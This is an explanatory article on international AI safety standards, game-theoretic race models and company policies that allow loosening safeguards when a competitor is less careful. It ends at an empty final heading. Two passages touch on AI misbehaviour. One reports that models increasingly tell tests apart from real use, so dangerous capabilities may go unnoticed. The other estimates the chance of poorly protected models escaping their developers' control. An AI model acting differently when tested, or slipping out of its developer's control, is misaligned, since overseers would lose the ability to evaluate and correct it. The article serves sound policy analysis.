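# International AI safety standards and the influence of competitors with weaker norms

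## What AI safety standards are, and why rivals' conduct matters

AI safety standards are rules and shared expectations about how people should build, test and use artificial intelligence so that it does not cause serious harm. Some are laws, and others are engineering documents, contract clauses, company policies or public promises. Most of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and people in nearly every country use them.

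Those companies compete, and so do their governments. Anyone deciding how much caution to accept tends to ask what happens if a competitor accepts less. The concern is a less constrained competitor, meaning a company or state with fewer legal, contractual or self-imposed limits on its AI than its rivals.

In discussions of AI safety, "standard" can mean a technical standard or a safety norm. A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements or methods, and it is usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to it. A safety norm is a shared expectation about how AI should be built, tested or used safely, whether or not it is written into law. According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), President Donald Trump and the heads of the largest American AI companies signed a set of "voluntary safety standards" in late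 September 2026. These are closer to safety norms than to standards in the engineering sense. Someone who complains that a rival "ignores the standards" could mean that it ignores technical standards, ignores safety norms or breaks the law.

### One requirement in five forms

The differences are easiest to see in the requirement that a developer test a new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. Evaluators give the model tasks such as finding exploitable flaws in software or helping a novice plan a biological weapon. They often test a version without its guardrails, the technical or procedural limits on what a system will do or may be used for, to find out what the model can do, including what it would normally refuse. They compare the results with a threshold, and the developer then releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back. The second *International AI Safety Report*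 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

When a safety requirement is a norm, companies only promise to meet it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to assess their models' risks before deployment and publish their safety protocols. Csernatoni objected in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024) that voluntary norms let companies pick which guidelines to follow. The September 2026 accord, which covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, has the same limitation for now, though Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

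Technical standards are supposed to define what counts as a test when a developer promises to test an AI system. In November 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a specification that adapts an existing series on software testing to AI systems in general. ISO is still preparing a companion document on red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has come closer to defining what counts as a test. The second draft of its guidelines on misuse of powerful models consists of voluntary best practices, with an appendix on model evaluations. A newer NIST draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, covers measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from a model's help. Developers are releasing models while the detailed methods for testing them are still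 in draft.

Some safety requirements are legally binding. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them and conduct and document adversarial testing. They must use "standardised protocols and tools", so the legal duty depends partly on technical work that is unfinished. California, New York and Illinois have instead built their frontier AI laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes these laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and defends their approach as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

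There is no equivalent federal statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws, and *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) covered a separate set of principles from a leading Democrat. Both were still proposals in the autumn of 2026. The White House has issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to design a framework through which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order binds the agencies, but developers may decline to take part, and it expressly rules out reading its section on the framework as authority for mandatory licensing. Outsiders cannot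 easily judge the framework because the White House had no plans to publish it when Forlini (2026) reported on it in August.

A contract can create a duty where no statute does. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to government evaluation of their models before public release. The office that runs these tests began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It was later renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). By May 2026, the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased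 models. It had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit new instructions from the commerce secretary. An agreement can give evaluators access to a company sooner than legislation would, but its terms can change when the government's priorities do.

Finally, a company can impose the requirement on itself through a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared in early 2026, OpenAI would halt further development of a model at its "critical" level until specified safeguards were in place. Meta would withhold a "high" risk model and stop developing a "critical" one. xAI used scores on public benchmarks to set its thresholds. These policies affect conduct. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. But the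 companies choose their own thresholds, and there is no standardised external audit of whether they keep to them.

| Form | Who sets it | Who follows it | What a breach brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | Governments, companies and experts, often at summits | Those who accept the expectation | Criticism, loss of trust |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies and agencies such as ISO and NIST | Those who choose to, or whom a law or contract obliges | Nothing by itself; perhaps a lost certificate or sale |
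| Law | Legislatures and regulators | Everyone within its scope | Investigation, fines or court orders |
| Contract term | The parties | The parties only | Remedies in the agreement, or its end |
| Company policy | The company | Its own staff | Whatever management decides, unless a law gives the policy force |

The bodies that set these rules sometimes have their own interests in them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. The center also tests models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, so a foreign government reading its guidelines has to consider both roles.

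### Civilian and military rules

Governments regulate civilian and military AI separately, for reasons that predate AI. Armed forces already answer to the law of armed conflict, which limits whom they may attack and with what weapons. Civilian product rules mostly exist to prevent injury, which weapons are meant to cause, so the two bodies of law set different requirements. Secrecy also restricts who may inspect military equipment. Under the EU's constitutional arrangements, national security remains the responsibility of the member states, so the EU AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. States discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, under a separate UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

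Civilian and military AI models overlap in who develops them and how they are tested. In mid-2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, so the developers of the best-known civilian models also supply the military. Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the defence department, decides which commercial models are capable enough in cyber operations to fall within the voluntary framework. A model may therefore be subject to a civilian release policy and a security agency's assessment, then to a third set of rules when the military uses it. Csernatoni saw military use as the least regulated, and argued that the lack of enforceable rules for military uses and mass surveillance risks a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers its standards because it expects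 or sees others doing so.

### Two conclusions from the same rival

A less constrained competitor faces weaker rules, but it may still act safely. A company with no legal duty to test may test thoroughly because its customers insist, while a company with an impressive framework may not follow it. Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The less constrained party is not always Chinese, since the American federal framework is looser than Article 55.

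Whether less constrained competitors in fact neglect safety is a separate question from what states can do to shape common standards. Evidence on neglect can show how large the problem is, but not whether governments have good tools to address it.

People who are sure that a rival is lax still draw opposite conclusions. Some conclude that constraints must go, or stay light, so that their own side can keep up. Trump gave this reason on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an earlier version of the executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. He said the United States was leading China and he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", Binkley (2026) reported in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. The order he signed twelve days later shortened the window for government access to frontier models from 90 days to 30, according to Tom's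 Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Others conclude that a lax rival makes common rules more necessary. In *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a United Nations University article from March 2026, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that if one country demands strict stress-testing and another does not, avoiding safety rules can become a competitive edge. Marwala wants governments to recognise each other's core safety standards and to make transparency a condition of market access. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also supported common action in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, calling for "shared responsibility and international cooperation", but did not mention lax rivals.

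Both camps accept that a party which binds itself alone may lose ground, but they disagree about how much, and about whether the rival would ever accept the same limits. The loss depends on the rule and on the developer's lead. A developer six months ahead that waits 30 days for a government review still has a five-month lead, and loses less if it runs its own tests during the review. A developer two weeks ahead could lose first place. Even if a rival agrees to common rules, they are little use if nobody can tell whether each side is keeping them, which is a central difficulty in any talks between Washington and Beijing. Bengio and colleagues add that international coordination has drawbacks, including slow negotiations and less room for countries to experiment.

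The argument for dropping constraints also overlooks that some safeguards benefit a country even if its rivals don't adopt them, so a rival's laxity is a poor reason to give those up. The model that alarmed officials in spring 2026 was American. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) traces the White House's change of position to Anthropic's announcement in April that it was limiting the release of Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. That month the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. A bank that learns of a flaw in its systems before attackers do is better off whether or not a Chinese developer tests its own models.

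### Three ways a lax rival matters

Rivals' conduct matters most directly because rivals can cause harm themselves. Companies deploy models far from where they build them, and the damage may fall in a country whose regulators had no say in the release. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, are the hardest case. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026. The US agency NIST assessed it but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Such a release also changes the marginal risk of a competitor's next model, which is the risk it adds compared with a stated baseline, such as models already available. Withholding a model prevents less harm if a freely available one already has the same dangerous capability. Stricter rules for careful developers do little about harm from a rival's models, so the options are to defend likely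 targets, or to influence the rival or its access to technology.

A rival can also matter without harming anyone, by leading others to loosen their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues explain that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and they see a similar trade-off for countries that think others are not adopting comparable measures. Game theorists have built formal models of this pressure. A developer that wrongly thinks a competitor has skipped its tests has the same motive to cut its own as one that is right, so reliable information about what the competitor is doing could relieve some of the pressure without any new rule.

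The slowest effect is on the shared rules. A developer can move work to a laxer jurisdiction, which United Nations University compares to a merchant docking further along the coast to avoid the king's tax. A large company can refuse to join a voluntary code, or a government can press another to exempt its firms. Even if every developer still under the rule tests exactly as before, the rule will cover a smaller share of the models in use. It also becomes harder to defend at home, because people who want to repeal it can point to the developers that have escaped it. For this effect, a rival's test results matter less than whether it has accepted the rule and what it would lose by leaving.

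## How competition puts pressure on safety

When a rival has lax safety standards, a developer's temptation to cut its own safety tests depends on what it would gain by finishing first and what it would lose if its system failed. Researchers study this trade-off with race models, simplified games in which each player chooses between speed and safety. These models show what has to be true for competition to lower safety, but they cannot predict what a particular company will do.

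### A race between identical teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that several later ones build on, in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

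A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster, whichever team that is. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Skill ranges from 0 to μ, so μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions gains one point, which is a huge advantage if μ is 0.1 and a small one if μ is 10.

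Suppose first that no team knows any skill level, even its own. The teams have nothing to distinguish them, so they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, whatever the number of rivals. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, because the winning project succeeds with probability s and the team values its own success e more than a rival's. The benefit of the cut is therefore εse/μ. The cost is that the team's own victories, which come with probability 1/n, are now riskier by ε, which makes ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the benefit and the cost are equal:

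se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

In the paper's formula, safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least ne. The formula describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

With μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 in a two-team race and 0.2 in a five-team race, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it has less to lose by making its own victory dangerous.

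If both teams chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that alone lowered its safety level to 0.9 would win about 60% of the time and succeed in nine-tenths of those wins, for an expected payoff of about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5, where neither gains from cutting further. Each then has an expected payoff of only 0.25, half of what it would have if the teams could hold each other to complete safety.

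### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of skill makes the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own skill, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Stronger teams therefore take more precautions than weaker ones. The strongest team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which every team happens to be weak.

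If everyone's skill is public, the leader looks at its lead over the second team, Δ, and chooses a safety level of Δ/e. A leader far ahead can be careful, while one with a narrow lead has to cut almost everything to stay in front. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows its own | All skill levels are public |
|---|---|---|---|
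| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's skill, including their own. Openness is safer than secrecy when enmity is moderate, but less safe when enmity is high and skill matters a great deal. Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, because a larger field then makes the winner less likely to be one of the weak teams that gamble.

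These results concern what teams know about each other's capabilities. In the model, each team correctly works out how careful its rivals will be, so the results are no argument against publishing safety tests, which would tell competitors about each other's precautions. But some disclosures reveal both precautions and capabilities. A detailed report on an AI system's dangerous capabilities, for example, also shows how close its developer is to the front of the race.

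### Races between states

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, two states compete for a dangerous military technology, and each gives up one unit of performance for every unit of safety. Better performance improves a state's odds of winning, and the race's "decisiveness" determines by how much. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 99% when it is 50.

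States thus gain more from cutting corners on safety when a race is more decisive. When luck dominates, a state that cuts a corner gains almost no advantage and has little reason to do it. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that, where risk is above zero, it rises with decisiveness if states know only their own capability or know nobody's. When capabilities are public, they proved only that an extremely decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by luck.

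Decisiveness also determines whether openness is dangerous. In the plotted case, which had high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities was safer than secrecy when decisiveness was below about 6 and riskier when it was above that. Rivals who know each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart, in which case the weaker one has little reason to take risks, or that they are nearly level, in which case both cut corners on safety.

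Today's frontier AI developers compete through a series of releases, and a company that comes second with one system can lead with the next. This seems less decisive than a race to a single invention. But a developer may see the next release as decisive if it believes the new system will speed up all its later research. In these models of competition, developers decide how much safety to trade for speed based on what they think winning is worth.

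Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the country rushed to build missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how a false belief about a rival can speed up a race. It is weaker evidence about safety, since a country can build many missiles without building them carelessly, and the researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model rather than to test it.

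Being behind does not always make a state reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves the risky technology alone unless it catches up, while a capable and very hostile one gambles on the technology to overtake its rival. Holding a rival back could therefore lower the risk in one rivalry and raise it in another.

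In Emery-Xu and colleagues' basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. When they let the loser's tests cause one too, both states became less careful. Caution slows each state down, but each gets only part of the benefit because the other's tests can still cause a disaster. AI developers are in this position whenever an AI model can do damage during testing, or when the runner-up releases its model anyway.

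### More firms, and firms that race at a loss

Companies also have to divide limited money, staff and computing power between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice for firms trying to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger part of its share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

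Their working paper also identifies a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A company leader can therefore sincerely warn about AI and ask for regulation while continuing to invest. This behaviour cannot confirm the model, because a leader who exaggerates the danger or expects to benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals could act the same way.

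More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. Below that number, they can make AGI safer, because a developer with more resources can put more into safety as well as speed. Above it, they make a catastrophe more likely. A government that limits computing power could therefore make the outcome worse if few firms are racing. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

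Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a firm may gain by credibly committing to caution, because competitors respond by slowing down and all of them can end up better off. The same is true in the two-team example from *Racing to the Precipice*. If one team publicly binds itself to a safety level of 0.8 before the other chooses, the other's best reply is about 0.69 instead of 0.5. The expected payoffs rise from 0.25 each to about 0.31 for the team that committed and 0.42 for its rival, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 27%. The rival gains more, which may be why a company would rather somebody else went first. A promise that the company can quietly drop has no such effect, since the rival would expect the company to return to 0.5.

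### When firms launch too early, and when they wait

Racing does not always lower safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, examines when two firms would launch AI products before knowing whether the products are safe. In its model, each firm can launch immediately and learn from what happens, or spend the first period on internal testing. If both wait, they share the later market equally, but if only one launches early and its product proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

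Choi and colleagues define a race to the bottom as a case where both firms launch early although they would earn more in total if both waited. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, a safe product earns 1 in each period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 5 in liability. An early launch then loses 0.2 on average in the first period. Suppose also that internal tests are perfect, the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and both periods count equally.

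- If the early firm later keeps 80% of the market, launching first is worth an extra 0.24. That outweighs the loss of 0.2, so both firms launch at once whatever they expect of each other.
- If it keeps 70%, launching first is worth only 0.16. A firm would not launch alone, but it would if it expected its rival to, because two firms that launch together split the early loss. Choi and colleagues attribute this outcome to a "fear of missing out".
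- If it keeps 60%, the advantage is worth 0.08 and both firms wait.

The outcome depends on what each firm believes about the other only in the 70% case. Reassurance could prevent a race there, but not in the 80% case, where a firm would launch even if it trusted its rival completely.

Similar technology makes the problem worse. When firms build on the same methods, a firm with a safe product can expect its rival's to be safe too, which makes reaching the market first more valuable. If the two products' risks were independent, the advantage in the 80% case would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19, and neither firm would launch alone.

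Competition can also make firms too reluctant to launch. If internal tests are poor and the products are similar, each firm may wait for its rival to launch and find out what goes wrong. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", because the firms' combined profits would be higher if both launched and learned from the results. Their finding depends on the assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which is not true of open-weight models.

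### A rival that starts with weaker norms

Most of these results come from races between players with the same preferences. The claim that strict rules would put a country or company at too great a disadvantage is about a race in which one side is careful and the other is not. A model of identical players can show how a careful player should respond to a careless rival, but not whether such a rival exists.

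Armstrong and colleagues did not publish this case, but it can be worked out from their rules. Suppose two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, neither knows any skill level, and one fixes its safety at 0.2 whatever the other does. If the careful team chooses a higher level s, it wins with probability (1.2 − s)²/2 and succeeds with probability s. Its expected payoff is the product of these probabilities, which is greatest at s = 0.4. It would have chosen 0.5 against an equal, so a rival whose safety is 0.3 lower reduces the careful team's best choice by only 0.1. Even against a rival with no precautions, its best choice is one-third.

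So a lax rival does give a careful developer a selfish reason to cut safety, but no reason to match the rival. The chance of disaster also depends on the reply:

| Careful team's safety | Its chance of winning | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (matches the rival) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.4 (best for itself) | 32% | 74% |
| 0.5 (no change) | 25% | 73% |
| 1.0 (complete safety) | 2% | 78% |

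People who want lighter rules are right that a team insisting on complete safety almost never wins and leaves the outcome to its careless rival. But staying in contention helps only if the team remains safer than that rival. Most of the danger in the table comes from the rival, and no choice by the careful team brings the risk below about 73%. On these numbers, a company policy that loosens safeguards when a competitor is less careful is defensible only if it limits how far the company can loosen them.

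In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster, and a state that cares more becomes less careful when it races one that cares less. They describe the first state as a democracy and the second as an autocracy because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. This analogy is not evidence that authoritarian governments build less safe AI. If a democracy wrongly assumes that an authoritarian rival cares less about disaster, it lowers its own safety needlessly.

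### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race for money in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, which were shared if the players tied.

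The risk from playing unsafe fell only on the player who did so. A player who won or tied could lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds they had played unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeats the game with language models as players, specifies that a player who finishes behind never faces this risk.

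Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. Participants played unsafe about as often when the maximum risk of losing everything was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of each person's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The payoffs may partly explain the first result. In a nine-round race, someone who plays unsafe just once against an opponent who is always safe wins the whole prize, with only a 10% chance of losing everything even under the 90% maximum.

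The researchers added the 10% condition after seeing the first results, and behaviour in that condition did differ from behaviour in the other two. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. One caption describes more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the regressions and the discussion indicate less unsafe play.

The findings behind the paper's title come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns without a prediction fixed beforehand. The main regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In one of them, a player whose opponent had just played unsafe had about 2.4 times the odds of playing unsafe too. But players in a pair share a history, and some pairs may have been more aggressive than others. In the analysis that the researchers registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link was weaker and narrowly missed the usual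 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

The evidence on falling behind is more fragile. When both players had just played safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe, but this result was significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 without it). When a player had just played unsafe and the opponent had not, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. The experiment therefore does not prove that falling behind makes people reckless.

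The experiment also could not show that competition lowers safety, because every participant had a competitor and there was no comparison group developing the technology alone. The harm fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* a disaster hurts everyone. The experiment does give some support to the idea that people respond to unsafe moves with unsafe moves, which is otherwise only an assumption of the theory.

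### What would make safety pay

In the Toulouse model, a government can change a firm's decision by raising its liability for failure. If liability in the earlier example rises from 5 to 7, an early launch loses 0.6 on average, and even a firm that would keep 80% of the market prefers to wait. Choi and colleagues calculate that the right liability for a single firm is the harm to society divided by (1 + the benefit to consumers), with both measured relative to the firm's profit. Competing firms need a higher liability, because each still wants to get ahead of the other. Liability is limited in practice, because a company cannot pay more than it owns.

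Reducing the reward for being first would also help. The first firm's advantage comes partly from the data its users generate and partly from the difficulty of switching to a competitor. Rules that make switching easier would reduce that advantage, but Choi and colleagues doubt that governments have many such tools and see a case for direct regulation, such as the EU AI Act. A waiting period that binds every competitor leaves the reward as large as before but stops anyone from winning it by skipping the wait. If one important rival is exempt, the others are again racing against a lax competitor.

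Rivals may also be able to trade. *The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, describes a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both do better by keeping the pact than breaking it, so no outside authority has to enforce it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence, depending on the gap between them, the winner's advantage and the harm from losing control of the technology.

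Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see a role for a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed, because private firms might respond by slowing down. In their model this works, as a private firm's commitment does, because competitors believe the project will stay cautious even when it falls behind. A government that fears losing to another country would find that hard to promise.

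## Company safety policies that loosen when a competitor is less careful

Several AI companies have set out in their published safety frameworks how they may respond to a less careful rival. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this practice in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London. Of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025, at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged a model's danger partly by comparing it with competitors' models. Some also allowed themselves to weaken their safeguards if a rival had a similar model with weaker ones.

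The argument for loosening safeguards when a competitor is less careful rests on marginal risk, because a safeguard may prevent little harm if the competitor's model already gives attackers the same help. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general but object to using a competitor as the baseline. A developer could instead compare its new model with the models available in 2023, a baseline that stays the same when a competitor becomes less careful. European transport regulators also use a relative test, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But an aviation company would be unlikely to persuade a regulator to accept weaker precautions because a competitor had caused more deaths.

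### What the clauses allow

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most explicit wording in October 2025:

| Company and version | When the clause applies | What the company may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Another developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |
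| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer builds or releases a model with "high" or "critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards in that area | Rigorously confirm the facts, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share supporting information |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security | Adjust the security it recommends | None in the clause itself |

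OpenAI's conditions are the strictest. OpenAI has to confirm what the rival has done, while Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI also has to remain safer than the rival, a limit that Anthropic's clause did not set. Google DeepMind's clause concerns security, meaning protection against theft of the model. The marginal argument is strongest there, because preventing theft achieves less if an equally capable model is free to download. The EU AI Act's code of practice appears to permit this comparison with open models for security, but Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether companies may use the comparison to relax other safeguards.

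These permissions grew over time. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. It broadened the exception in October 2024. OpenAI first added such a clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September.

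Meta built the comparison into its threshold. A model counted as "critical" only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that model. Taken literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would qualify, because the other would make the same attack possible. Williams and colleagues could not tell how Meta applied the test. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its own with "existing tools, such as internet search", which may include competitors' models.

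All this describes what companies may do. Williams and colleagues report no case in which a company had used its clause.

### What a company would have to judge

To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish how capable the rival's model is, how well the rival has protected it, and how the total risk would change if the company relaxed its own safeguards.

A model's capability is hard to judge, even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Outsiders usually have less information. A rival's published results may come from different tests or exaggerate what its model can do, and a company that believes them may loosen its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Open-weight models are easier to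 assess because anyone can test them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. But these are exceptions, and rivals have little reason to help a competitor show that they are careless.

The rival's safeguards are even harder to see. A developer may keep some of them secret so that attackers cannot work around them. Others, such as checks on customers before they get access, don't show up in the model's answers. Two companies may also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar safeguard is weak evidence that a rival is less careful. According to Williams and colleagues, companies appear to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. A company that misjudges its rival's safeguards will probably underestimate them, especially when doing so would save it money.

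Even a company that judged the rival correctly could be wrong about total risk. Loosening its own safeguards leaves the total risk from deliberate misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. Attackers may not know which model is the least protected, and may try the most famous one instead. Using two models together can also make an attack easier than using either alone.

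Each additional careless company adds to the risk of accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, the number of people harmed depends on how many use it, so a second careless company exposes a second group of users. The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of poorly protected models. If one such model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is nearly 2%, and higher if they can help each other. The marginal argument is therefore reasonable for some kinds of misuse but weak for most accidents, and neither Anthropic's clause nor OpenAI's distinguished between misuse and accidents.

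Legal liability may give companies another reason for caution. A company that recognises a danger, installs a safeguard and then removes it because a competitor had none will struggle to convince a court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause it. Some courts would hold each mine liable, even though no single owner could have prevented the illness.

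### How small increases add up

The total number of serious accidents can grow even if no company breaks its policy. In an invented example, five companies, A to E, each have a model that causes two serious accidents a year, ten in total. Company A, which has no relevant policy, weakens its safeguards, and its model now causes three. The other four have policies that let them loosen their safeguards in response to a less careful rival, provided that their own change adds no more than 10% to the current total. They do so in turn, each using its full allowance.

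| Latest company to loosen | Total accidents, 10% rule only | Total accidents if B to E must also stay safer than A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| A | 11 | 11 |
| B | 12.1 | 11.9 |
| C | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| D | 14.6 | 13.7 |
| E | 16.1 | 14.6 |

Under the 10% rule alone, the total rises by 61%. E's model now causes about 3.5 accidents a year and A's causes 3, so A can call E less careful and start another round. After ten such steps, the total would be about 26.

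The last column adds a condition like OpenAI's. Companies B to E stop at 2.9 accidents each, just below A, so the total still rises by 46% but then stays there unless A gets worse. A fixed baseline would work better. If the four companies measured every change against the original total of ten accidents, A would already have used up the allowance and none of them could loosen.

Williams and colleagues call this gradual accumulation a "boiling frog" effect and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom set off by one company's defection. The gradual version is harder to notice because each company can defend its own decision and nobody is responsible for their combined effect.

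### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

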